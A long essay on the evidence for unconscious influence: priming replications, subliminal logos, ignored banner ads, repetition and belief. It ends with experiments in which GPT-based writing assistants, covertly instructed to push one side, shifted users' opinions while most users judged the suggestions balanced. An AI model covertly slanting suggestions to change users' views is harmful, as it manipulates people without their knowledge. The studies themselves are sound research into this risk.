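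All 12 successes came from teams that included at least one of the original authors. Those teams ran 18 replications, with an average effect (d) of 0.40. Independent teams ran the other 52, and none succeeded. Their average effect was 0.002, with a margin of error of about 0.03. If priming had no effect, about one of the 52 would be expected to reach significance in the right direction by chance, so zero would be unsurprising.

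Defenders of priming have argued that the effects depend on subtle features of the setting, or on skills that the original researchers had and others lacked. Either could be true of a particular experiment, but more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications, and it is very unlikely that all of them missed the necessary conditions. Mac Giolla and colleagues also found that one of 27 preregistered replications succeeded, compared with 11 of the other 43. That fits the suspicion that some earlier successes depended on flexible analysis, though preregistration and independence may overlap too much to separate their effects.

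A better objection is that replicators don't choose findings at random. They may have picked the ones that looked least plausible, in which case the failures would be weak evidence about the rest of the literature. Mac Giolla and colleagues accept this but note that independent teams had tested 35 different findings without confirming any. They conclude that advocates of priming now have the burden of proof, which seems fair.

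### Why the published average looks so different

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Priming Behavior*, a meta-analysis of 351 studies. The average effect size was 0.37, close to the 0.35 that Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016) had found in 133 studies. Subliminal cues had about as large an effect as visible ones (0.41 and 0.36). Dai and colleagues described priming as a real phenomenon that remains after the best available corrections for bias.

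If the true effect were 0.37 everywhere, a replication with 126 participants (the median in Mac Giolla and colleagues' review) would detect it about 55% of the time. More than 20 of the 52 independent replications should have succeeded, but none did. Sampling error can't explain that gap, so either the findings chosen for replication were unusually weak or the published average is much too high.

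Publication bias can inflate an average no matter how many studies it includes, because adding studies selected in the same way makes the average more precise but no more accurate. A close replication avoids much of this problem because the selection of earlier results can't affect its new result.

Researchers can try to correct the average by making assumptions about which results went missing. Dai and colleagues tried several, and the answer depended heavily on the assumption:

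| What the estimate includes or assumes | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| All studies, with no correction | 0.37 |
| Unpublished results only | 0.26 |
| Strong preference for significant results in either direction | 0.27 |
| Significant results 10,000 times as likely to appear | 0.14 |
| Strong preference for results in the predicted direction | 0.03 |
| Preregistered results only | 0.02 |

The estimates of 0.27 and 0.03 differ because they rest on different explanations for why so few results are in the wrong direction. The higher estimate assumes that journals would readily publish a significant effect in the wrong direction, so the rarity of such effects suggests that priming works. The lower one assumes that researchers and journals discard these results, in which case their rarity shows very little. The second assumption seems closer to how people would treat a study in which, say,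 reminders of God made participants less generous, contrary to the theory.

The 0.03 figure shows that bias alone could have produced nearly all of the average effect. It doesn't prove that the true effect is close to zero, because it depends on assuming severe selection. Dai and colleagues wrote that the effect remained significant even under the most severe kind of bias, which is hard to reconcile with their own figure.

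The 0.14 is probably their best evidence. It comes almost entirely from results that were not significant in the predicted direction, and even those lean towards priming. But the correction assumes that there was no further selection among the unsuccessful results. When Mac Giolla and colleagues recalculated the statistics, some original studies that had been counted as successes narrowly missed significance, with p-values from 0.052 to 0.079. If near misses are published more often than clear failures, the unsuccessful results will lean towards priming as well.

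Dai and colleagues put little weight on the preregistered results because there were only 13, most of them from replications. They also suggest that journals may now prefer failed replications to successful ones. Thirteen results are too few to settle the matter, and their margin of error is wide (−0.20 to 0.24), but it does exclude 0.37.

### The case of the slow walkers

Replication Index's *Elderly Priming*, a reassessment that the research-methods blog published in August 2026, shows how a literature can look successful while its central result keeps failing to appear. In 1996 John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences that contained words related to old age. They ran the experiment twice, with 30 students each time, and found very large effects. Later articles cited the result and built on it, but many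 of them did not reproduce the basic difference between old-age words and a control condition:

| Year | Effect of old-age words compared with a control (d) | What the article reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1.04 and 0.79 | The words made people walk more slowly |
| 1998 | 0.25 and 0.29, not significant | People walked faster if they had also judged a particular old person |
| 2002 | 0.57 and 0.54, not significant | The words affected people high in self-consciousness |
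| 2006 | 0.23, not significant | Words about youth made people walk faster |
| 2008 | −0.05 | The effect on an anagram task depended on the rule for when to stop |
| 2011 | 0.70 and 1.03 | The words affected walking speed and working memory |

The articles from 1998 to 2008 each presented a moderator, a condition that changes the size or direction of an effect, so each could be counted as a success. But four articles in a row found no significant effect in the basic comparison.

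Replication Index pooled the 15 tests that existed by 2012 and corrected for publication bias. The average effect was 0.42, close to what Dai and colleagues found, but the margin of error ran from −0.01 to 0.71, and the true effect in a new study could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.10 to 1.03. If the true effect was 0.42, an experiment with 30 people would have had about a 20% chance of reaching significance, so two such experiments would both reach it only about 4% of the time.

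In 2012 Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with more people, timed them automatically, and found no slowing. In a second experiment, they led some experimenters to expect that the old-age words would slow people down, and the words appeared to do so only with those experimenters. Bargh replied that his own experimenters had not known who had read which words. If so, their expectations can't explain his result, but Doyen's first experiment still failed to reproduce it.

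The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had believed in priming, urged its leading researchers to settle the question with careful replications. They never ran the joint study. With 400 participants, it would have detected an effect of 0.40 about 98% of the time. Large independent replications have since failed, and those failures are better evidence against elderly priming than the pooled figure for 2012, which was too uncertain to show much in either direction.

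Replication Index goes further in *Priming* (2026), arguing that if priming were robust, its defenders would still be running experiments instead of averaging old ones. The argument has some merit, but researchers may abandon a topic for other reasons. Bargh told a journalist that he would not ask graduate students worried about finding jobs to work on stigmatised research. Some researchers also still report effects. *In Visceral Control* (2025), for example, found that the colour orange could influence hungry people's choices of food products.

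That result, like the one with Lipton Ice, depends on a need. A need plausibly explains why a cue would affect some people and not others, and Karremans and colleagues supported this explanation by making people thirsty. But thirst is also a moderator, and the research on slow walkers shows why a moderator needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

### What masked words and pictures can do

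Evidence that masked words and pictures affect recognition is much stronger. Marcel's result with "salt" and "pepper" is an early example, usually explained as the hidden word activating related ones. A 2009 meta-analysis by Van den Bussche and colleagues, cited by Dai and colleagues, found an average effect of 0.80 for subliminal cues in such experiments.

In these experiments, a hidden word only has to affect a response that comes almost at once and depends directly on the word's meaning. Each person responds many times, with related and unrelated cues, so small differences in speed are easy to measure. They are harder to detect in the corridor experiment because each student walked only once and people differ a great deal in how fast they walk.

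Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues (2013), in *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, used the method with familiar brands. People decided whether strings of letters were words. Before each string, a logo appeared for 17 milliseconds between masks. When the string came a third of a second after the logo, the 24 people in this condition recognised brand names such as "MCDONALD'S" 55 milliseconds faster after the matching logo than after a different one. They were also 21 milliseconds faster to recognise associated words, such as "HAMBURGER".

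Muscarella and colleagues called these logos "minimally conscious" because people may have seen parts of them. They report a similar influence in a second experiment with logos that people did not consciously see. Earlier studies generally found that such effects fade within a few hundred milliseconds, but here brand names still had an advantage of about 25 milliseconds after five seconds. The advantage for associated words was no longer reliable after one second.

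A logo may need to activate more than its own name to influence a purchase, and those wider associations seem to have faded first. Participants in this experiment also didn't choose any products. Their faster recognition of "MCDONALD'S" is good evidence that their brains processed the logo, but it doesn't show that they wanted McDonald's food. Even the five-second effect was much shorter than the 15-minute wait that eliminated brand priming in Smarandescu and Shimp's simulated shop.

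## What happens to things people can see but ignore?

Banners and sidebars, unlike masked words, are in plain view, but people are usually looking at something else. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the marketing researcher Chris Janiszewski studied this kind of exposure by putting advertisements beside text that people were reading, as in a newspaper. He found that people could come to like a brand more without remembering that they had seen it. He also reported that liking depended on which side of the text the advertisement was on, and attributed this to the brain's two hemispheres specializing in different things.

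This was good news for advertisers, who often pay according to how many people an advertisement reaches, whether or not anyone looks at it. In *The Eye of the Beholder*, a dissertation on ignored advertising, Duff (2009) says researchers tended to assume that an ignored advertisement would at worst have no effect, but that assumption is doubtful.

### Banners above an article

Fang, Singh and Ahluwalia (2007), in *An Examination of Different Explanations for the Mere Exposure Effect*, asked students to read a five-page article about online education carefully and told them to expect questions on it. Banner advertisements rotated above the text for five seconds each. One advertised a digital camera with an unfamiliar brand name, Pretec, and appeared 0, 5 or 20 times. Students had to spend at least 45 seconds on each page, so every banner had time to appear.

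Afterwards, the students tried to identify the brand name as the banner slowly emerged from visual noise. Those who had never been shown it took 9.0 seconds on average, compared with 8.3 seconds after five exposures and 7.9 after 20, so repetition had made the banner easier to process. Positive reactions to it, on a nine-point scale, averaged 3.91 with no exposures, 4.73 after five and 5.11 after 20. The gain after 20 exposures corresponds to a d of about 0.6, several times what the largest experiments on visible repetition have found. But each average came from fewer than 40 students, and the margin of error on d is almost 0.5.

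Students who had been shown the Pretec banner did little better than chance when asked to pick which of two banners had been on the pages. Across this experiment and a second one, about 54% chose correctly, with a margin of error of six percentage points. If the true figure were 60%, the top of that range, a fifth of the students would have recognised the banner and the rest would have guessed. That fifth would have had to raise their ratings by about six points each on a nine-point scale to produce the whole increase in liking, so recognition can't be the main explanation. The students may still have glanced at the banner and forgotten it.

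The second experiment tested the two fluency accounts, one in which people mistake ease for liking and one in which ease is itself pleasant. All 304 students listened to soft music while they read. Before the students rated the banner, Fang and colleagues told some that the music might make things easier to process and asked them to ignore that ease. This instruction should remove the effect only if people mistake ease for liking. They told others that the music might affect their feelings and asked them to ignore those feelings, which should remove the effect only if people rely directly on a pleasant feeling.

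| Instruction before rating | Liking, never shown the banner | Liking, shown it five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 5.92 |
| Ignore any effect of the music | 4.76 | 5.77 |
| Ignore the feeling of ease | 4.81 | 4.72 |
| Ignore your feelings | 4.83 | 4.74 |

The effect disappeared both when students were told to ignore their feelings and when they were told to ignore ease. Fang and colleagues conclude that ease produces a good feeling, which then influences how people interpret the ease. They say this rules out the purely cognitive account, but that follows only if students treated ease and feelings as separate. When asked how far they had ignored their feelings, students told to ignore them averaged 5.47 out of 9 and students told to ignore ease averaged 4.92, which is not a reliable difference. Both instructions may have worked by making students distrust whatever reaction they had.

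### Where people look

Eye tracking shows more directly what people ignore. Duff describes an experiment by Burke and colleagues in which people searching a page rarely looked at the banners. Static banners still slowed the search by about 6.5% compared with plain grey boxes. People had to give the banners some attention to avoid them.

Lee and Ahn (2012), in *Attention to Banner Ads and Their Effectiveness*, found that animated banners attracted less attention than static ones, and that attention to animated banners improved memory less. More than half of the participants could not recognise the advertised brand, yet the animated banner still influenced attitudes toward it. Lee and Ahn take this as evidence of unconscious processing, but it is weaker evidence than Fang's because a substantial minority did recognise the brand.

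People can also look at an advertisement and overlook the product. In *The Contribution of Attention to the Mere Exposure Effect*, Yagi and Inoue (2018) showed participants eight advertisements, each with a cosmetic product on one half and an attractive woman on the other. Each advertisement appeared eight times, for half a second each time. Participants then rated old and new images from 1 to 5, with different groups rating different parts of the picture.

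| What people rated | People | Effect of exposure (d, within people) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole advertisement | 24 | 0.48 |
| The woman | 38 | 0.57 |
| The product | 36 | 0.10 |
| The product, after instructions to concentrate on it | 30 | 0.68 |

Repetition made people like the woman better, but it reliably did the same for the product only when they had tried to concentrate on it. Yagi and Inoue suggest that the woman's face captured their attention. With 36 people, the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect for the product, since the margin of error on the 0.10 is about 0.33. The direct comparisons between experiments are more convincing, because the effect for products was reliably smaller than for women and smaller than for products people had concentrated on. However, telling people to concentrate on the products may also have suggested that the products were important.

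Yagi and Inoue also cite an earlier study in which people repeatedly saw a red polygon overlapping a green one and attended to one colour. Only the shapes they had attended to became more likeable, although the ignored shapes had appeared in the same place for just as long.

### When ignoring something makes people like it less

Someone looking for a particular cable in a drawer has to dismiss the other cables, and it helps if she doesn't keep going back to them. Many psychologists think the brain suppresses its response to things it has dismissed, and that people later experience some of this suppression as mild dislike. They call this effect distractor devaluation.

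*Emotions and personality traits as high-level factors in visual attention* describes the original 2003 experiment by Raymond and colleagues. Two meaningless patterns appeared side by side, and people pressed a key to show where the target pattern was. They then judged how cheery or dreary a single pattern looked. They rated ignored patterns lower than patterns they had never seen. The comparison with unseen patterns is essential because a gap between chosen and ignored items could also arise if people came to like what they chose. *Valuation of Go Stimuli or Devaluation of No-Go Stimuli?* reports such an increase in liking after a task in which people respond to some items and hold back from others.

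Researchers have since found devaluation with faces, line drawings and geometric figures. In one experiment that Duff cites, people repeatedly picked out letters in one font and ignored letters in another. Later, in what they thought was a separate task, they gave lower ratings to new letters in the ignored font. Because the effect spread to new letters, it would matter to a company that uses the same typeface everywhere.

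Janiszewski's early work suggested that advertisements benefit from exposure even when people don't attend to them, but *The influence of selective attention and inattention to products on subsequent choice* (Janiszewski, Kuo and Tavassoli, 2012) found evidence of harm. In its five experiments, people were more likely to choose products they had previously attended to and more likely to reject those they had neglected. *Increased Preference and Value of Consumer Products by Attentional Selection* likewise reports that paying selective attention to a product makes people value it more.

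Duff tested whether the direction of the effect depends on a person's goal. In her main experiment, 188 students looked at 20 pages of an online news site. Half browsed whatever interested them, and half searched for answers to questions. Within each half, some saw unfamiliar brand logos on the pages and others did not. Everyone then rated the logos from 1 to 8.

| What the students were doing | Liking, logos not shown | Liking, logos shown | Difference |
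|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | 4.54 | 4.84 | +0.30 |
| Searching | 4.63 | 4.21 | −0.42 |

The same logos on the same pages became more popular with the browsers and less popular with the searchers. The margin of error on each difference is about 0.31, so the increase narrowly misses the usual standard of significance. Duff counted it as significant because she had predicted its direction and used a more lenient test. The decrease is significant under either test. The clearest result is the 0.63 gap between browsers and searchers who had seen the logos.

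Students who found the advertisements more intrusive did not give lower ratings to the logos they had seen, which is evidence against annoyance as the explanation. Students who were better at controlling their attention lowered their ratings more, as expected if the dislike came from successfully ignoring the logos. In a smaller experiment, people who had been searching also later responded to the logos more slowly than people who had been browsing.

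Fang's students also had a task, yet they came to like the banner. They were reading an article from beginning to end and could ignore the top of the screen, while Duff's searchers had to scan each page and reject whatever was not the answer. This difference could explain the conflicting results, though nobody has compared careful reading with searching in a single experiment.

If this explanation is right, it leads to a prediction about software. Suppose a woman is correcting a contract in a word processor that has an AI button in the margin and a panel offering to rewrite each clause. Whenever she searches for a command or a date, she has to ignore the button and the panel, so she should come to like them slightly less. If she is idly scrolling through old documents instead, she should come to like them slightly more. She need not know why in either case. Unnoticed influence can therefore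 work against the company that added the button.

The prediction covers only how she feels about the button, the panel and perhaps the brand. A suggested clause can give her a reason to change her mind only if she reads it, and then she is no longer ignoring it. Both effects should be weaker for software she already knows than for an unknown logo.

### Brands inside programmes and games

A brand placed in a television programme is harder to skip than a banner because it is part of what people came to see, much like a sponsored recommendation in an AI answer. In a 2007 experiment with a real broadcast, Matthes, Schemer and Wirth varied how often a brand appeared. Frequent placement improved opinions of the brand, even though viewers did not recall it, but only among those who were absorbed in the programme and knew little about how advertisers try to influence people. It made opinions worse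 among viewers who were less absorbed and knew more about advertisers' methods.

That reversal is hard to explain if repetition automatically makes people like things more. An absorbed viewer may take the brand as part of the scene, while a bored one who knows how placement works has time to notice that someone is trying to sell her something. She can resent the attempt without knowing whether it has affected her.

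In one meta-analysis, brand placement in video games had a small average effect on brand attitudes (a correlation of 0.11, or a d of about 0.2). Some studies found that placements harmed the brand. In *Brand placements in video games*, Ingendahl, Vogel and colleagues suggest that this is because games have both pleasant and unpleasant moments. A driver in a racing game may pass one billboard while taking the lead and another while crashing.

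In one experiment, players of a game collected a life-saving serum from rooms on Mars. Each room had an invented brand name on its walls and a container that either held good serum or exploded. The brands were only decoration for some players, while others learned that the brands had made the serum and that they should remember which ones were faulty.

In the first experiment (71 players), those with a reason to attend to the brands clearly preferred the ones that had usually come with good serum (d = 0.74). Players who saw the names as decoration showed almost no preference (d = 0.06). In the second experiment (102 players), each brand always came with the same outcome, and the effect was 0.82 when brands mattered to the game and 0.22 when they did not. Both results fit the evidence that pairing something with pleasant things changes attitudes much less when people are busy with something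 else.

The second experiment also used the method in which half of the participants reverse their answers when they cannot remember a pairing. The results suggested that the game had influenced some attitudes even when players did not remember what had happened in the room. This is some of the better evidence for an effect without memory, though players may have noticed the pairings at the time and then forgotten them.

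### Familiar candidates

Campaigns put names on lawn signs and billboards in the hope that familiarity will win votes. Barack Obama's campaign also bought billboards in a racing game. *Name Recognition and Candidate Support* (Kam and Zechmeister, 2013) found in three laboratory experiments that a familiar name could increase support for a candidate. A major reason was that people took the familiar name as a sign that the candidate could win. The effect faded when people learned who the incumbent was. A field study with yard signs before a county election also found an effect.

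The same inference about a candidate's chances could explain the result of *Headlines win elections*. The inference is fairly sensible, though voters may not notice they are making it.

Green, Krasno and colleagues placed lawn signs in randomly chosen precincts during four elections (*The Effects of Lawn Signs on Vote Outcomes*, 2016). The signs raised the advertised candidates' vote shares by a percentage point or two on average, which could decide a close local race. But lawn signs also show voters that their neighbours support a candidate, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of seeing a name.

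### Do repeated claims come to seem true?

For opinions, the most relevant effect of repetition is probably on belief. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. In a typical study, people read a set of statements and later judge the truth of a longer list that includes some of them. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, Ye and colleagues found that repeated statements seemed truer by 0.37 standard deviations (0.30 to 0.44).

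This literature has the usual problems. An earlier review found that 96% of studies had reported significant results, and 139 of the 182 studies raised some concerns about bias, mostly because researchers had not registered their analyses. Many articles also left out statistics that Ye and colleagues needed, so they had to estimate them. But the average effect stayed between 0.35 and 0.44 across different estimates, and studies with a low risk of bias did not give reliably different results from the rest. The evidence for this effect is much stronger than the evidence for behavioural priming.

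A recent registered replication found a smaller effect. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) had 296 Americans rate how interesting they found 36 false statements, half of them conspiracy theories. Immediately after, the participants rated the truth of those statements and 36 new ones, from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). One statement was that a hurricane is a cyclone that occurs over land, and another was that vaccines contain tiny mind-control devices.

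Repetition raised the average rating of trivia from 2.80 to 2.95 and of conspiracy theories from 2.83 to 2.91. The effects were reliable but small (d = 0.26 and 0.18, within people). Both averages stayed on the "false" side of the scale, so a single repetition mostly made people a little less sure that a claim was wrong. This experiment can't show whether hundreds of repetitions would lead people to believe a claim.

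Prior opinions do not fully protect people from the effects of repetition. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports this effect among people who accept climate science. Bowes and Fazio cite evidence that repetition can still affect judgements a month later, far longer than any brand-priming effect has lasted.

However, most of these participants were not ignoring the statements. Bowes and Fazio's participants read each one and said how interesting it was. They were more like someone who reads a sentence in an AI summary without checking it than someone who never looks at the sidebar. Ye and colleagues found that what people do when they first see a claim matters, and they suggest asking people to judge its accuracy at that point or clearly labelling it as true or false. Someone focused on another task is unlikely to check a claim,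 but she may not read it either.

### From the laboratory to real advertising

Most of the experiments on banners, logos and placements had between 20 and 50 people in each group and asked for ratings within the same session. The lecture-slide experiment is a partial exception, because students still preferred the logos three days later. Fang's and Duff's experiments were also done before preregistration was common in this field. The results may still be right, but effects of 0.4 to 0.7 from samples of that size will probably shrink when someone repeats the experiments with more people.

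Companies can test advertising on a far larger scale by randomly withholding it from some users. Lewis and Reiley (2014), in *Online Ads and Offline Sales*, did this with 1.6 million customers of a large retailer that advertised on Yahoo. The advertisements increased purchases by about 5%, and 78% of the increase came from people who never clicked on one. This supports Fang and colleagues' warning that clicks are a poor measure of whether a banner works. The result does not show that these buyers ignored the advertisements, because people can read one with interest and later buy in a shop without clicking.

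A 5% increase in spending is valuable to a retailer but tiny by laboratory standards. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, a study of 25 large field experiments, Lewis and Rao (2015) found that the standard deviation of individual spending is often about ten times the average. If customers spend $10 on average with a standard deviation of $100, a 5% increase is 50 cents, and the standardized effect (d) is 0.50/100, or 0.005. An experimenter would need more than 600,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. The effect of 20 exposures on liking for the Pretec banner was about 120 times as large.

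The two figures measure different things. Purchases depend on price, need and habit, while the students only had to rate a banner for an unfamiliar brand. Some customers in field experiments also never have the advertisement on their screens long enough to see it. A real increase in liking could therefore produce very few extra sales. But the comparison does show that a laboratory effect on liking is weak evidence of what people will do.

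*The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) analysed 432 experiments on Google's advertising network. The median campaign increased visits to the advertiser's website by 17% and purchases or similar actions by 8%. If ten people in 1,000 would have visited anyway, a 17% increase adds fewer than two visitors. Most campaigns still had a modest positive effect four weeks after they ended.

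Political candidates have had less success. In *Do Online Advertisements Increase Political Candidates' Name Recognition or Favorability?* (Broockman and Green, 2014), two candidates showed a heavy volume of Facebook advertisements to randomly chosen groups of voters for a week. Telephone interviewers then questioned the voters in a seemingly unrelated survey. In some cases, voters who had been sent the advertisements were more likely to remember them, but they were no more likely to recognise the candidate's name or think well of the candidate.

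## Do biased AI writing suggestions change opinions unnoticed?

A writing suggestion appears at the cursor, where the writer is already looking, rather than off to the side like a banner. Even simple suggestions can affect what people write. *When Stereotypes GTG* cites earlier experiments in which people wrote more positive reviews when their predictive text leaned positive, and more negative reviews when it leaned negative. Jakesch and colleagues ran the first large test of whether suggestions also change what writers think, which is harder to show.

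In one experiment, researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a post about whether social media is good for society, on a site made to look like Reddit. About a third wrote without help. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested a continuation soon after they stopped typing. These writers were split into two groups. Using instructions the writers couldn't see, the researchers told the model to argue in one group that social media is good for society, and in the other that it is bad. The software repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because the model otherwise tended to agree with writers who opposed the view it was told to argue.

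Independent judges then rated the posts sentence by sentence. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the assistant's position. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (d = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted answers about as far in the other direction (d = 0.19). Having an assistant can't by itself explain shifts in opposite directions, so the slant must have mattered.

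Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask people what they had thought before the task, because they worried that asking beforehand would make people feel committed to their opinions. Even these recollections differed by about 0.14 standard deviations depending on the assistant, presumably because people's new opinions had affected their memory of the old ones. Someone who misremembers her earlier opinion is unlikely to notice that it has changed.

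### Five topics and an earlier baseline

Williams-Ceci and colleagues dealt with this problem and tested more topics in two 2026 experiments. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and could press the tab key to add them to their essays. A third group wrote without an assistant after reading a list of the AI's arguments for testing. Everyone then took a survey that included unrelated questions to help disguise the one about testing.

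People who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group on a five-point scale. If individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which would be typical for such a scale, the effect size (d) would be about 0.4, twice what Jakesch and colleagues found. The list of arguments had a weaker effect.

In the other experiment, 1,097 participants gave their opinions weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant used GPT-4. According to the Cornell University press release *AI assistants can sway writers’ attitudes, even when they’re watching for bias* (2026), its suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms and conservative on felons' voting and fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete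 may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because the Eighth Amendment prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

People who saw the suggestions moved from their earlier answers toward the AI's position, and the control group did not move. This is the best evidence so far that writing suggestions change stated opinions. Having a baseline makes it possible to measure the change directly instead of inferring it from a difference between two groups after the task. The assistant leaned left on two topics and right on the other two, so a general political drift between the surveys is unlikely to explain the result.

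### What the writers missed

The suggestions took up a lot of people's attention, so this is neither subliminal influence nor incidental exposure like that from banners. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions with a slanted assistant. One complained, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." This person had started typing faster to stop the suggestions from appearing.

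Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 of the sessions that Jakesch and colleagues recorded. The average session lasted about 250 seconds, with suggestions on screen for about 110 of them. People took 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people who wrote alone, probably because reading and judging suggestions took up much of the time they saved.

Most people missed the slant and its effect on them. In the 2026 experiments, about three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. Jakesch and colleagues found that people noticed a slant more often when they disagreed with it. Of those whose views the assistant supported, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose views it opposed.

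These answers are weaker evidence of unawareness than they seem. The "reasonable and balanced" question combines two judgments, and a writer may find every suggestion reasonable without having considered whether they were balanced. Many people who denied being influenced may also have been right. In the 2023 experiment, an increase from 35% to 45% requires only one person in ten to change their answer, while between 20% and 34% of participants said that the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. Everyone who changed could have been among those who said so. The larger shift in 2026 makes this less likely, since an average of half a point is equivalent to half of the participants moving by a full point, or a quarter of them by two. A direct test would measure the shift only among people who denied being influenced.

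In the interviews, people judged suggestions one at a time by whether they agreed with them, which may explain how someone can read every suggestion and still miss the slant. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted points about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". A writer who accepts only true statements can still produce a one-sided essay. Another participant argued that they hadn't been influenced because they had rejected some suggestions, but rejecting a sentence gave them no control over which ideas the assistant offered.

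Some people did recognise the influence once they watched the replay. One said the suggestions had partly convinced them that social media does more harm than good. So people can sometimes notice the influence, although these people may have worked it out during the interview.

### Why would a suggestion change an opinion?

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the 2026 experiments were not designed to find the mechanism. She lists three possible explanations, all starting from the fact that the suggestions changed what people wrote.

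According to self-perception theory, people without a settled opinion work out what they think by looking at what they have said or done, as an observer would. Someone who has just written four sentences against fracking may conclude that she is against fracking. This fits the finding that the assistants changed people's posts more than their later opinions (d of about 0.5 compared with 0.2). Jakesch and colleagues add that the assistant strongly influenced people who accepted many suggestions, but this is weak support for the theory because people accept more suggestions when they already agree with them.

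Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts, such as "I support the death penalty" and "I have just argued against it". People can relieve it by changing their opinion to match what they argued. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024) tested the theory with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. They asked some people to write an essay against their own position, stressing that this was voluntary, and instructed others to write one. The theory predicts more opinion change in people who feel they had a choice, since the others can tell themselves they were only following instructions. The 1983 experiment on which the study was modelled had ten people per group and found a very large effect (d = 2.40), but the replication found no significant difference between people given a choice and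 people instructed to write.

However, people who had argued against their own position ended up with different attitudes from people who had written a neutral essay. In the Association for Psychological Science article *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says this tends to support the core hypothesis of dissonance theory, while Vaidis emphasises the lack of an effect of choice. This matters for writing assistants because composing an argument can shift a person's stated attitude, whichever theory explains it. Dissonance seems a poor explanation for the effect of writing assistants, though, because writers mostly accepted suggestions they agreed with and so had little inconsistency to feel uncomfortable about.

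The third possibility is biased scanning. People answering a survey question rarely consult everything they know, and rely instead on whatever comes to mind. A writer who has spent four minutes reading about cyberbullying and addiction will have those thoughts ready when someone asks her about social media. One of Bhat's interviewees described this, saying that after a suggestion about the harms they "started thinking less about the pros".

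The recorded sessions also fit this account. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did. When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were about four times as high, and the odds that they wrote about it in their own words were 1.65 times as high. For example, if 20% of people who saw no suggestion about addiction wrote about it in their own words, about 29% of those who saw one would. But some of this association runs the other way, because the software continues whatever the writer has started. A person who begins a sentence about addiction will get a suggestion about addiction.

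A simpler explanation, and perhaps the most benign, is that the assistant may have given people arguments they had not thought of. One interviewee said that "misinformation" and "hate speech" would not otherwise have occurred to them. Two results seem to count against this explanation. The static list also gave people arguments for testing but changed their opinions less. And people in the 2023 experiment favoured the assistant's side from their first sentence, whereas new arguments should have won them over gradually.

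Neither result is decisive. People can skim a list and forget it, whereas a suggestion appears just when the writer needs something to say. A slant in the first sentence shows when the text changed, but the opinion may have changed at a different time. New information and biased scanning together seem to explain the results best, but the experiments can't separate their effects. A better test would show everyone the same sentences at the same moments, disable the tab key for half of the writers, and have another group read along without writing.

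### People who accepted none of the text

In the testing experiment, about 30% of people with an assistant accepted none of its words, but their attitudes were also closer to its position than the control group's. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that "mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough". These people read reasons for holding an opinion, so this differs from the mere exposure effect that Zajonc studied.

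People also put themselves in this group by refusing suggestions, rather than being assigned to it at random, so they may have differed from everyone else from the start. Suppose confident writers tend to ignore an assistant and also tend to like standardised tests because they did well on them. If their average opinion was already 3.4 before the experiment and the control group's was 3.0, they would seem to have moved 0.4 points toward the AI's position even though their opinions had not changed.

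Selection could also hide a real effect. Jakesch and colleagues found that people accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant. If the people who used none of its text were mostly opponents, they probably started further from its position than the control group, which would make it more striking if they ended up closer. Nobody can tell from the testing experiment alone which bias was larger. The experiment with a baseline is better suited to this question because it compares people's answers with their own earlier ones. Scientific American reports that the shift among people who used none of the text held across the topics.

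If the effect is real, ordinary reading can explain it, since people can be persuaded by a newspaper column without copying any of it. People who reject a suggestion may also write about its topic anyway. One interviewee did this after rejecting a suggestion because they wanted to put their own "spin" on it. But two others disliked the assistant's slant and argued against it. If people are persuaded by what they write, this should have pushed their opinions the other way.

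### Why did the warnings fail?

In the experiment with four topics, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift in opinions. This surprised the researchers, because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

Warnings do reduce persuasion in open conversations with a chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political questions with a model that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a short notice saying that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Without the notice, opinions moved by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The notice reduced that shift by about 48%, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points.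 Also telling people which side the model would argue had no detectable additional effect.

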